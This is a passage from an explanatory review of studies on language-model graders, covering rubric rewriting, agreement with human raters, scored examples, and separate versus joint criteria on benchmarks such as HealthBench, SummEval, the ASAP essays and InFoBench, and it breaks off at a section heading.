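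The procedure had little chance to work on HealthBench. The editor changed only 5 of the 34 criteria, and those five applied to 120 of the 799 test items (15%), so even a sizable gain on those items would be hard to see in an alpha computed over all 799. None of the five had suitable examples, so the edits changed only the wording. Agreement with physicians fell by 0.023, with an interval that excludes zero, but a study that makes nine comparisons will often produce one such result by chance, and the p-value after correcting for this is 0.155. Agreement fell almost as far when random clauses were rewritten, from 0.681 to 0.665, compared with 0.659 for the targeted edits, so the choice of clauses probably had little to do with the fall.

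On USR, alpha rose by 0.027, less than the 0.05 threshold the researchers had set, and most of that rise also appeared in the control. The graders already agreed well on several of the six qualities, so there was less disagreement to reduce. The study can't establish whether this explains the small rise or whether the method doesn't work on such data.

### Criterion C31: a correct explanation and the wrong verdict

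Graders can also agree because they make the same mistake. Before the main experiment, Han and Kim checked each grader on 30 invented items, half of them plainly good and half plainly bad. One pair tested a HealthBench criterion labelled C31, which a response passes only if it doesn't seek more information from the user. A response fails the first of the criterion's two steps if it asks follow-up questions, and the second if it states what further information would help. The grader should return "met" only if the response passes both.

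In the invented case, a user says that a clinic's directory lists Desk Azure as the place to collect a printed visit summary, then asks where to collect it. The good response names Desk Azure, while the bad one asks which desk the directory lists and which document the user is collecting, although the user has already stated both.

Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the criterion as met for both responses. For the bad one, it correctly wrote that the response contains follow-up questions and should fail the first step, but then concluded that "the criteria is met (meaning it fails the rubric requirement)". GPT-6 Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, also passed both responses, but it returned only a score, so its error may have had a different cause.

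Han and Kim describe this as an ambiguity in how a negated criterion maps to an output value. It looks more like a model error made likelier by the wording, because the text states which result should produce which verdict and a careful reader could reach only one answer. Haiku seems to have treated "met" as "the thing the criterion describes has happened". A developer could avoid this error by asking the grader whether the response requests more information and having a program convert a yes into a fail.

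Searching for disagreement among graders wouldn't reliably find this fault. If all five graders inverted the verdict, the disagreement rate would be zero and the item would count as perfect agreement in alpha. The procedure selected five HealthBench criteria, and C31 was not among them. A single human verdict on the bad response would have exposed the mistake.

### An editor without labels has to guess

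Graders can agree more with one another while their agreement with people stays the same or falls. Suppose a clause says that a good summary "selects the important content", and one summary includes every key fact plus a trivial one. Three graders pass it because nothing important is missing, and two fail it because of the trivial fact. The experts who scored the dataset cared only about omissions, so they would pass it.

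Before any rewriting, four of the ten pairs of graders agree, and the majority verdict matches the experts. The editor now has to choose a reading:

| | Pairs of graders that agree | Graders that match the experts | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clause | 4 of 10 | 3 of 5 | Right |
| Rewritten to penalize only omissions | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | Right |
| Rewritten to penalize trivia too | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 | Wrong |

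Consensus rises by the same amount whichever reading the editor picks. The graders' verdicts and explanations show the editor that a clause has two readings, but not which one the experts had in mind. An editor that always sided with the majority of graders would make the panel unanimous without changing its majority verdict, even when that verdict was wrong. Over many clauses, some guesses would help and others would hurt. This fits the SummEval result, although the study did not check which reading the editor chose for each clause.

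The attached examples don't solve this problem, because they come from outputs on which all five graders agreed. They show how the graders interpret the rubric, which may differ from how the raters interpret it.

Another possible explanation is that the editor, a Claude model, wrote in a way that the three Claude graders interpreted similarly. The data give this only limited support. On SummEval, the average weighted kappa among the Claude graders rose from 0.707 to 0.757. It rose more among three small models from different companies, one of them Claude Haiku, from 0.578 to 0.654. However, after the rewriting, Opus and Sonnet changed their scores more often in repeated runs on the same items.

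### When graders agree on something people don't value

The guessing explanation applies to clauses that graders read in different ways. Graders may also share a reading that people don't hold, in which case the graders won't disagree with each other. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this seems to happen. Five models graded 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people had scored every answer, so the researchers could compare pairs of graders, pairs of people, and pairs made up of a grader and a person.

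| Criterion | Two graders | Two people | Grader and person | Grader–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

The figures are average correlations. On the first two criteria, the graders agreed with each other about as well as people did, but much less with people. The first column alone therefore doesn't show that the models could replace the raters. On task quality, which covers verifiable requirements, most of the gap disappeared. This contrast is based on a single verifiable criterion, so it may not hold for others.

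A fair comparison measures graders and people against the same kind of target. Averaging three raters removes some of their individual noise, so the average is easier to match than any one rater. On task quality, the graders' correlation is 0.418 with individual raters but 0.519 with the three-person average. Comparing 0.519 with the correlation of 0.474 between two people would make the graders look better than human raters. To avoid this, Mukherjee and colleagues also left out one rater at a time and compared both that rater and the graders with the average of the other two.

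They express those results as angles. Once the mean is subtracted from each list of scores, the angle between two lists is θ = arccos |r|, where r is their correlation. Proportional lists give 0° and uncorrelated lists give 90°. On linguistic acceptability, the average grader was 75.4° from the two-rater reference and the left-out person was 64.4° from it, or correlations of roughly 0.25 and 0.43. On task quality, the angles were 60.7° and 56.4°.

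Averaging more graders helped less than one might expect. Combining all five reduced the angle on linguistic acceptability to 67.6°, and extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models gives 66.5°, still worse than the single left-out person. For hallucinations, the projected limit is 64.6°, against 63.8° for a person. That gap is under one degree and comes from a curve fitted to five models, so it is weak support for the claim that no such panel could match a person. There is stronger support for the main pattern, that averaging cancels errors that differ between graders but leaves the ones they share. A later section covers such shared errors on nine datasets.

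Mukherjee and colleagues discuss a parent's question about a nine-year-old with a cut forehead. They contrast an answer that recommends a plastic surgeon with one that also considers who is nearby and affordable. They suggest that graders reward medical completeness, while people also value access and reassurance. They chose four such items by hand to illustrate the idea, so the items can't show how much of the gap between graders and people it explains.

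This evidence makes the SummEval result less surprising. Han and Kim's procedure can revise only the clauses on which the graders disagree. If all five graders ignore something that raters care about, the clause looks clear and the editor doesn't change it.

### Examples that people have scored

Human-scored examples contain the information that the label-free editor lacks. Mukherjee and colleagues included up to three in the prompts of three open models, which graded answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The correlation with human scores rose from 0.106 to 0.184 for Sarvam-M and from 0.124 to 0.166 for Gemma 3, but only from 0.011 to 0.019 for Aya Expanse. All three correlations remained low, and the examples did not improve Sarvam-M's correlation on the completeness criterion.

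The improvement seems to involve more than using the scale differently. The researchers rescaled the scores from trained versions of two of the models to fit up to 160 human-scored items. This rescaling reached 0.144 for Sarvam-M and was unreliable with fewer than about 40 items.

They also divided the change in each model's scores into a stretch of its original scores, a movement toward the human scores, and a remainder. The movement toward the human scores accounted for at most 3.5% of the change in every case. The measure uses squared distances, which make modest effects look small, just as a correlation of 0.184 explains only 3.4% of the variance. The small share therefore mostly reflects how far the models' scores ended up from the human scores, and it doesn't prove that the examples failed to bring them closer.

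### Dropping criteria without human labels

Deleting contested criteria avoids the need to guess their meaning. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, score each criterion by how often all the graders agree on it:

q = (1 + number of outputs with full agreement) / (2 + number of outputs graded)

The added 1 and 2 keep q close to one half when a criterion has very little data. If the graders agree fully on 9 of 10 outputs for one criterion, its q is 10/12, or 0.83. If they agree fully on 8 of 10 for another, its q is 9/12, or 0.75. With a threshold of 0.80, the method keeps the first criterion and drops the second. The method needs at least three graders to give a useful signal.

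On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, agreement between the graders' majority verdict and people rose from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743, although the method uses no human labels to choose criteria. This doesn't contradict *Agreement Without Alignment*, because the two results measure different things. In that paper, Han and Kim changed the wording and tested whether the graders then scored the same outputs more like people, whereas dropping a criterion doesn't change any verdict on the criteria that remain.

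Suppose a grader matches people on 90% of 60 easy verdicts and 60% of 40 hard ones, for an overall agreement of 78%. Deleting the criteria behind the hard verdicts raises agreement to 90% without improving the grader, because the remaining verdicts are easier, as with graders that abstain. If the deleted criteria concerned the quality of a legal argument, the new rubric might be more reliable but less useful.

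The filter's choice of criteria matters, because deleting criteria at random wouldn't be expected to raise kappa. Chen and colleagues don't report how many criteria the method kept on JudgmentBench, but on two sets of financial tasks it kept only 46% and 42%. The gains on those financial tasks are also weaker evidence about agreement with human raters, since a language model produced the reference labels.

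On the legal tasks, consensus among graders (q) correlated only weakly with agreement with people across criteria (0.127). The graders also gave a yes on 55.6% to 62.9% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for people, and the filter didn't fully remove that difference. Graders that are all too lenient on a criterion agree with each other, which can help the criterion pass the filter.

### Using human preferences to choose criteria

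*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) starts from pairs of responses in which one is labeled as preferred. A model lists the qualities on which the two responses differ, and the method merges similar items into a set of 20 criteria. Some criteria, such as length, distinguish the responses without favoring the better one, because the longer response may win only about half the time. The repair step scores both responses on each criterion and keeps those on which the preferred response usually scores higher.

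This selection raised the graders' accuracy at predicting preferences on new pairs from 65.0% to 68.6%, but agreement among graders (alpha) fell from 0.531 to 0.499. The two figures come from different three-model panels with one model in common, so the comparison is approximate.

The gain in accuracy differed widely between datasets. It was about 10.5 points on UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from an AI model, but averaged about 1.4 points on the three datasets with human preferences. Alpha was almost unchanged on UltraFeedback and fell by 0.036 to 0.059 on each of the other three, so on those datasets agreement with people improved slightly while consensus declined.

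Much of the gain also came from recovering accuracy that the original rubric had lost. When DeepSeek-V3 gave a direct verdict, it was right 67.8% of the time with no rubric, 65.2% with the original rubric and 68.6% with the repaired one. Kimi K2.5 was right 70.5% of the time with the repaired rubric and 70.3% with none, and the smaller Qwen3-32B did better with none. Roy and colleagues show that preferences can help to choose between criteria, but not that the resulting rubric is much better than the grader's own judgment.

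| Method | Repair | Human data used for the repair | Agreement among graders | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Without Alignment*, SummEval | Rewrites contested clauses | None | Alpha 0.577 to 0.646 | No detected change |
| Chen and colleagues, JudgmentBench | Drops contested criteria | None | Selected to be high | Kappa 0.604 to 0.743, on fewer criteria |
| Roy and colleagues, four datasets | Drops criteria that don't favor the preferred response | Preferences between pairs, except on UltraFeedback | Alpha 0.531 to 0.499 | Accuracy 65.0% to 68.6% |

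Han and Kim recommend using the graders' disagreement to locate unclear clauses, then using a few human labels or the raters' original instructions to decide what each clause should mean. The labels are most useful on outputs where different readings of a clause lead to different scores, such as the summary with one trivial fact. A developer also needs labels on some outputs where the graders agree, because graders can make the same error, as they did on C31.

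## Adding examples and context to rubrics for essays and instruction following

A grader's prompt can include examples scored by humans, along with the background information that the raters had. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested these additions on student essays and on chatbots' answers to detailed instructions. On the essays, they brought GPT-4o's scores closer to the human scores on all 13 criteria. Llama 3.1 70B improved significantly on two criteria and got significantly worse on three. Neither model clearly improved on instruction following.

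### Essays, chatbot answers and five versions of the prompt

The essays come from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a collection of about 13,000 essays by students in grades 7 to 10. The researchers used three of its eight writing assignments. For assignment 1, eighth-graders wrote to a newspaper about whether computers are good for people. For assignments 4 and 6, tenth-graders read a text and answered a question about it. Trained raters gave each essay one overall score.

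The separate criterion scores come from a later project, Mathias and Bhattacharyya's *ASAP++*, in which other annotators scored the assignment 1 essays on ideas, organization, word choice, sentence fluency and conventions (spelling, grammar and punctuation). For assignments 4 and 6, the criteria were content, adherence to the question, language and narrativity (how coherent the answer is).

The chatbot answers come from *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that splits each instruction into yes-or-no questions. Three experts read five chatbots' answers to 50 instructions. They first scored each answer from 1 to 5, then answered the yes-or-no questions about it. Unlike with the essays, the same people applied both rubrics to the same requirements.

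Both graders date from 2024 and are much less capable than the models in the bar-exam study or in Han and Kim's rewriting experiment, so the effects may differ in size for newer models. Scored examples still seem to help newer models. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 marked short biology answers best with ten examples, the largest number tested.

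Huynh and colleagues gave the graders these versions of each rubric:

| Version | What the grader scores | Requests | Scored examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original holistic | Overall quality | One | 10–18 for essays, none for chatbot answers |
| Holistic with three examples | Overall quality | One | 3 |
| Joint | Each criterion | One for all criteria | None |
| Separate | Each criterion | One per criterion | None |
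| Edited | Each criterion | One per criterion | 3, plus added context |

The human scores stayed the same throughout. A grader's score was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If the model put 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 3, the score was 3.6. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau-b, resampled the data 1,000 times, and called a difference significant if its interval excluded zero.

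### What the examples and context added

The edited version differs from the joint version in two ways, because it also uses separate requests. The effect of the examples and context therefore shows in the comparison between the edited and separate versions:

| | GPT-4o, separate | GPT-4o, edited | Llama, separate | Llama, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment 1, word choice | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
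| Assignment 1, average of five criteria | 0.449 | 0.535 | 0.539 | 0.520 |
| Assignment 4, average of four criteria | 0.658 | 0.675 | 0.671 | 0.668 |
| Assignment 6, average of four criteria | 0.575 | 0.620 | 0.613 | 0.625 |

If we ignore ties, a rise of 0.10 in tau means that the grader puts about five more of every hundred pairs of essays in the same order as the human scores do. GPT-4o's gain on word choice was about that size. Its gains on assignment 4 were much smaller, between 0.012 and 0.025, but still significant.

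Llama's three significant losses were all on assignment 1, and its two gains were on assignment 6. GPT-4o with the edited rubric came within 0.02 of Llama without it on all 13 criteria. Perhaps the examples supplied something that Llama could already infer from the rubric. Or both models may have been near a limit set by the human labels, since most ASAP++ essays had only one annotator and a single person's scores are noisy. The second explanation would explain Llama's lack of improvement but not its losses.

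The study also can't show whether the examples or the context helped GPT-4o, because no version of the prompt added only one of them. For assignment 1, the separate version already included the student's grade and said that the essay was a first draft written in 45 minutes. The edited version added a description of how a committee chooses sample papers, an instruction to score unfinished papers on what the student completed, and a note that the student could have corrected errors and omissions with more time. That note might make a grader more tolerant of spelling mistakes, and GPT-4o's largest gain, from 0.362 to 0.472, was on conventions. But the three examples could have had the same effect.

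It's also unclear whether GPT-4o got better at judging word choice in particular. Each of the three example essays scored consistently high, medium or low across all the criteria. None combined good ideas with poor spelling, so a grader could learn from them what a good essay looks like without learning to tell the criteria apart.

Doing that would somewhat improve a grader's agreement with the human labels, because the labeling procedure pulled criterion scores toward the overall score. When a criterion score differed by two or more points from an original rater's overall score, Mathias and Bhattacharyya had a second annotator score the essay and kept whichever result was closer to the overall scores. About a sixth of the essays needed one. Criterion scores tend to rise and fall together even without this procedure. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) found that models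 asked only for an overall score sometimes correlated better with human scores on a criterion than models asked about that criterion.

### How a scored example can change a grader's scores

A scored example can show where one level ends and the next begins. In the ASAP rubric for assignment 1, an essay at level 2 has general reasons with details that are unelaborated or merely listed, and one at level 3 has minimal elaboration. Careful readers could easily disagree about where "unelaborated" becomes "minimal". *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation* (Stahl, Nehring and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an example from the raters' guidelines that helps locate this boundary. The student argues that computers hurt the eyes of children, teenagers and adults, and mentions a few specifics such as MySpace. According to the attached explanation, the essay is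 "sufficiently developed to move into the score point '3' range".

That example shows that a few specifics are enough for a 3, but not how much less would still be enough. An example that just misses a 3 would make the cutoff clearer. The ASAP raters had something similar for assignment 6, with three sample essays for each middle level, one near the top of the level, one in the middle and one near the bottom. The three examples in the edited rubric were far apart on the scale, so they couldn't help much in telling a 3 from a 4. Examples at every level seem to help more. In *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026), two examples per level raised one grader's accuracy on essays that deserved a 4 from 42.7% to 61.2%.

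An example can also set the level of the whole scale. A grader that compares eighth-graders with professional writers will score nearly everyone too low, and showing it a typical eighth-grade essay marked 4 could correct that. Huynh and colleagues chose tau partly because it is unaffected when all scores shift up or down together, so their results may understate how useful the examples were.

The error in level can be large. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) reports that the best model without examples gave a 5 or 6 to only 9% of the essays that human raters had scored that high. A statistical correction that was fitted to 100 human-scored essays and also used essay length raised the share to 71%. The choice of examples can also cause errors in level. In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026), examples chosen for their similarity to the essay pulled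 scores toward the most recent example, while a fixed set of one perfect, one average and one failed essay gave a stable range.

Finally, an example can convey a standard that the rubric leaves out. The ASAP raters for assignment 1 had instructions not to count errors in spelling, punctuation, grammar or usage, but the descriptions of the six levels don't include this rule. Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, gave GPT-3.5 and Llama the level descriptions without the rule. They found that the models counted spelling and grammar mistakes while the human raters mostly didn't, and suggested that raters often overlook parts of the rubric. For assignment 1, a simpler explanation is that the raters were following their instructions.

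An essay that Kundu and Barbosa later added as an example begins "Coumputors are mind browning on what they can do", and a human rater gave it 4 out of 6. This is good evidence that an essay with bad spelling can still get a decent score. But they attached an explanation that the errors "detract from the overall quality", which suggests the opposite. With two examples, GPT-3.5's correlation with one rater still rose from 0.36 to 0.65 on a sample of 100 essays.

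An example conveys such a rule less precisely than a sentence does. The misspelled essay might have earned its 4 because raters ignore spelling, or because it was long enough to make up for the mistakes. When the developer knows the rule, it is safer to write it down. Examples are more useful for boundaries that are hard to describe in words, like the one between "unelaborated" and "minimal".

### Fewer examples, and examples from other tasks

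The holistic essay rubrics came with 10 to 18 examples, and Huynh and colleagues tested the effect of keeping only three. GPT-4o's agreement with the raters fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on assignment 1 and from 0.695 to 0.687 on assignment 4, but it rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on assignment 6. All three changes were significant. Llama's agreement barely changed on assignments 1 and 4 and rose from 0.666 to 0.680 on assignment 6.

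The examples for assignments 1 and 4 included explanations of their scores, and the ones for assignment 6 didn't. Removing examples with explanations may hurt more than removing examples with only scores. But assignment 6 also has a rubric written for its specific question, which might make examples less necessary. Three assignments are too few to separate these two possible causes, or to rule out that some sets of three examples were better than others.

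For the chatbot answers, the researchers added three examples to a holistic rubric that had none. Tau rose from 0.536 to 0.585 for GPT-4o and from 0.470 to 0.578 for Llama. Neither increase was significant, although both were larger than most of the significant changes on essays. The result is inconclusive because the researchers had only 250 chatbot answers, compared with nearly 1,800 essays for each assignment.

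GPT-4o's tau depended more on how much the experts agreed with one another than on the examples. Without examples, it was 0.792 on answers to which all three experts gave the same score, 0.559 where two of them agreed, and 0.220 where none did. Adding examples raised these figures by 0.011, 0.025 and 0.048. Part of the difference between the groups may come from the answers themselves, because experts are more likely to agree on obviously good or bad answers, which are also easier to rank.

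On the yes-or-no questions, examples and context made almost no difference. Between the separate and edited versions, GPT-4o went from 0.464 to 0.471 and Llama from 0.445 to 0.426. This is probably because the examples concerned different questions. They were a pair of tables about landmarks and rocks, a failed attempt at a video title, and a household budget. If the grader had to decide whether every chapter in a list includes a description, and some chapters had only a subtitle, none of these examples would show whether a subtitle counts.

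Example essays don't have this problem because they answer the same assignment and are scored with the same rubric as the essay being graded. Examples of overall scores may also transfer better than examples of yes-or-no answers, since a score of 1 means roughly the same thing for every instruction. The larger increases on the holistic rubric fit this idea but are too uncertain to confirm it.

The examples were also inconsistent. For the household budget, the answer is no to whether the response is a table, but yes to whether "the generated table" is complete. A grader could reasonably learn from these answers either that the response counts as a table or that it doesn't.

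### One request for each criterion, or one for all of them

Scores from separate requests usually agreed better with human scores than those from a joint request did. On the essays, separate requests were significantly better in 17 of the 26 comparisons (13 criteria, each with two graders). The joint request was significantly better in four, all with GPT-4o.

The difference was much larger for chatbot answers:

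| | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 |
| Llama | 0.166 | 0.445 |

When one request contained several questions, the models put most of their probability on "yes" for question after question. Their answers looked more like the experts' when each question had its own request.

This skew would be easy to miss with percent agreement. Qin and colleagues had an earlier model, GPT-4, answer the questions in a single conversation, with its previous answers in view. They reported that it matched the experts' majority verdict 89% of the time. But when GPT-4 graded six chatbots on the full benchmark, it judged that they met between 78% and 89% of the requirements. If the share was similar for the answers that the experts graded, a grader could come close to 89% agreement just by saying yes every time.

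Huynh and colleagues attribute the problem to confirmation bias, in which an early impression of an answer affects every later verdict. Their essay results offer some support. For GPT-4o, agreement was higher with the joint request than with separate ones on the first criterion in the list (by 0.023 on assignment 4 and 0.042 on assignment 6) and lower on the third (by 0.032 and 0.014). The third criterion, language, also had the lowest agreement when graded separately, so its position explains only part of its low agreement in the joint request. Shuffling the criteria would have tested the effect of position directly, but the researchers kept the order fixed. A later section covers experiments on how criteria in the same prompt affect each other.

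### Why separate criteria didn't reliably beat an overall score

Huynh and colleagues expected analytic rubrics to produce better agreement than holistic ones, because each decision is simpler. Human data from Qin and colleagues gave good reason to expect this. Their three experts agreed more on which of two chatbots had answered better when the comparison used the share of requirements met (kappa 0.532) rather than 1–5 scores (kappa 0.284).

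The graders didn't show the same advantage. On the chatbot answers, GPT-4o reached 0.536 with the holistic rubric and 0.464 with separate questions, and Llama reached 0.470 and 0.445. On essays, the result depended on the assignment, the criterion and the model. Earlier studies cited in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) also found that graders sometimes agree better with people when the graders make one overall judgment.

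The statistic may explain part of the gap on chatbot answers. Tau-b can't reach 1 when the human labels have many ties and the grader's scores have few. If a share p of the human answers are yes and the grader's scores never tie, the highest possible value is √(2p(1 − p)), which is 0.71 when half the answers are yes and 0.57 when 80% are. The experts' averaged 1–5 scores have far fewer ties, so their limit is much closer to 1. It isn't clear from the paper whether the correlation used individual yes-or-no verdicts or the share of yes answers for each response. If it used individual verdicts, 0.464 may be a better result than 0.536.

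They offer two explanations. One is the complexity of the rubric, meaning how many things a rater must consider at once, how much these depend on each other, and how much ambiguity the rater must resolve. Each level of the holistic rubric for assignment 1 combines elaboration, organization, fluency and awareness of the audience, so splitting it up should help more than splitting up a simple rubric. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation. Its joint analytic scores beat the original holistic score on four of five criteria for assignment 1, where the holistic score was 0.437, but on only one of four criteria for each of the other assignments.

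Llama's results don't fit this pattern, since its holistic score on assignment 1 was 0.576, higher than its score on any of the five criteria in any version. The holistic and analytic figures also use human labels from different raters with different training, which could explain some of the difference between them. Assignment 1 also differs from the others in its task as well as its rubric, because students write an opinion rather than a response to a text.

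Their other explanation, the way the criterion scores are combined, matters when one side of the comparison uses an overall score and the other uses separate criteria. It doesn't explain GPT-4o's score of only 0.167 with joint requests, because the experts in that comparison had answered the same yes-or-no questions. The skew toward yes is a better explanation, and separate requests removed most of the gap.

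For essays, the researchers combined the criteria by Pareto dominance. Essay A counts as better than essay B only if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. They chose this rule to avoid making up weights, since the two essay rubrics don't cover quite the same qualities. But one criterion is enough to block a preference:

| | Ideas | Organization | Word choice | Fluency | Conventions | Average |
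|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Essay B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.2 |

Essay A is clearly better on four criteria, but neither essay dominates the other because B has better spelling and grammar. The raters who gave the overall scores for assignment 1 had instructions to ignore spelling and grammar, so they would presumably prefer A. Dominance is also harder to establish from the grader's scores than from human scores. Human scores are whole numbers, and a tie on one criterion doesn't block dominance, but the grader's scores have decimals, so a difference as small as 3.98 against 4.01 can block it.

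On assignment 1, GPT-4o's own overall score had a tau of 0.437 with the raters' overall scores. When the researchers instead combined its separate criterion scores by dominance, tau was only 0.279, or 0.401 with the edited rubric. Averaging is a common alternative. *Unleashing Large Language Models' Proficiency in Zero-shot Essay Scoring* (Lee, Cai and colleagues, 2024) averaged criterion scores from separate conversations and then rescaled them, so a high score on one criterion could make up for a low one on another.

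For chatbot answers, the combined score was the share of questions answered yes. This gives every requirement the same weight, so the score can favor the response a rater likes less. One InFoBench instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from different customers, five positive and five negative, each starting with "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. Suppose response A has a balanced set of reviews and an accurate summary, but one review is two sentences long, the reviews start with "Guest", and the summary has three sentences. Response B follows the format, but nine of its ten reviews are positive and its summary misses the main complaint.

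| Requirement | Response A | Response B | Possible weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes hotel reviews | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Exactly ten, from ten customers | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Each review is one sentence | No | Yes | 1 |
| Five positive and five negative | Yes | No | 3 |
| Each starts with "CUSTOMER" and a number | No | Yes | 1 |
| Includes a summary | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| The summary has two sentences | No | Yes | 1 |
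| The summary captures the main points | Yes | No | 3 |
| **Share met, equal weights** | **5/8 = 0.63** | **6/8 = 0.75** | |
| **Share met, weighted** | **9/12 = 0.75** | **6/12 = 0.50** | |

In the experts' 1–5 rubric, a 4 is for answers that are mostly accurate with slight errors, and a 3 is for answers that lack critical details or contain inaccuracies. An expert would probably give A a 4 and B a 3, but B scores higher when all eight questions have equal weight. A grader could therefore answer every question correctly and still disagree with the expert about which response is better. Adding scored examples would not fix this, but tripling the weight of the two content requirements puts A ahead.

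The weights in this example are invented, but a developer could base real ones on the InFoBench data, in which experts gave both kinds of score to the same answers. The developer could estimate how much each type of requirement affects the overall score, then check the weights on answers that weren't used to fit them.

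## Scored examples, split-up criteria and automatic tuning compared with simple rubrics

On student essays, scored examples and added context helped GPT-4o but did little for Llama. Developers can elaborate on a prompt in many other ways, but each adds work and chances for mistakes. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), compared a plain prompt containing the experts' own rubric with four more elaborate designs. The plain prompt usually had the lowest error, although the study's headline figure measures something else.

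### Five designs and four benchmarks

All five designs start from the rubric that the experts used.

- The single-rubric design sends the rubric, the task and the response in one request and gets back one score.
- In metaprompting, a language model first rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, decision rules, an output format and worked examples. The grader then uses the new version.
- The list-of-items design makes a separate request for each item on a checklist, gets a 0 or 1 each time, and adds them up.
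- In criteria decomposition, a model splits a general rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an optimizer chooses how much each one counts.
- DSPy prompt optimization uses DSPy, a software library that tries out different instructions and sample gradings and keeps the combination with the lowest error.

The last two designs need scored responses to tune on. Expert scores were scarce, so the researchers made synthetic data. GPT-4.1 wrote each response to earn a particular score, o4-mini scored it, and the researchers kept it only if the two scores matched. An expert then reviewed the set and corrected any wrong scores.

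| Benchmark | Material | Expert scores |
|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 235 argumentative essays by students in grades 6 to 12 | 1–6, from two or three raters |
| HarmBench | 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests | 0–3, adding up three raters' 0-or-1 verdicts |
| BioTAQ | 48 answers to specialized biology questions | Points on checklists of 1 to 22 items, averaged over three biologists |
| TwistDNA | 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier | 0–6, from one biologist per log |

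The human scores in HarmBench don't quite match the grader's rubric. A human score of 1 means that one of the three raters thought the response complied, but the rubric defines a 1 as minimal help with the request. Comparing the two therefore treats disagreement among raters as partial compliance.

The graders were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All are older than the main graders in the bar-exam study. The researchers left out reasoning models because of their cost and variability.

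They measured normalized mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the grader's score g and the expert score h, divided by the width of the scale:

NMAE = (1/n) Σ |gᵢ − hᵢ| / (highest score − lowest score)

Zero is perfect, and an error of 0.2 on the 1–6 essay scale means the grader is off by one point on average. Unlike Kendall's tau, this measure penalizes severity.

### What the reduction of 9 to 25 points compares

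Dev and colleagues report that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but the baseline models also used the single rubric. On TwistDNA, error fell from 0.129 with the small model GPT-4.1 nano to 0.038 with GPT-4.1. On HarmBench, it fell from 0.346 with Prometheus 1, an older 13-billion-parameter model trained specifically for grading, to 0.098 with GPT-4.1. These reductions show that better models grade better with the same kind of prompt, which is a different claim from the one in the study's title.

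To compare the designs, we need to hold the models fixed. This table averages the published errors over the same five graders:

| Design | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.168 | 0.058 |
| Metaprompting | 0.135 | 0.454 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| List of items | – | – | 0.146 | 0.092 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.156 | 0.257 | – | – |
| DSPy | 0.258 | 0.205 | 0.215 | 0.190 |

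The single rubric has the lowest average error on three of the four benchmarks, which mostly supports the claim in the paper's title. On the fourth, BioTAQ, the list of items worked better for the three weaker models. It lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 but raised GPT-4.1's from 0.120 to 0.144. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be chance. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria in one prompt, which fits Huynh and colleagues' finding that separate requests usually helped.

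Some of the worst results seem to come from broken prompts. With metaprompting on HarmBench, four of the five models had an error of 0.436 or 0.437. With DSPy on TwistDNA, four had the same error, 0.188. The models were probably giving nearly every response the same score, since different models would otherwise be unlikely to have such similar errors. A developer could detect this without human labels by counting how often the grader gives each score.

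A rewritten rubric can also contain gaps that barely affect the average error. In the metaprompted essay rubric, a score of 4 requires at least level 4 on argument, evidence and organization, while a score of 3 requires at least one quality at level 2. An essay at level 3 on every quality therefore doesn't fit the rules for any score. The graders presumably gave such essays a 3 anyway, since the average error on PERSUADE hardly changed.

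### The comparison with nonexperts

GPT-4.1 with the single rubric was about as accurate as people without expertise. Three administrative assistants each scored 47 essays after eight practice questions, and three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology each scored all 48 BioTAQ answers. In the most cautious analysis, GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than the assistants' on the essays and 1.5 points lower on biology. Only the essay difference was statistically significant. The researchers calculated that their data could reliably detect differences of at least about 3.5 points on the essays and 8 points on biology, so both estimates are rough.

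The difference in cost is much clearer. Scoring 47 essays took a person five hours and cost $300, while GPT-4.1 took ten seconds and cost $0.19. These figures leave out the cost of the expert scores needed to measure how accurate each was.

### Why the tuned prompts did badly on real responses

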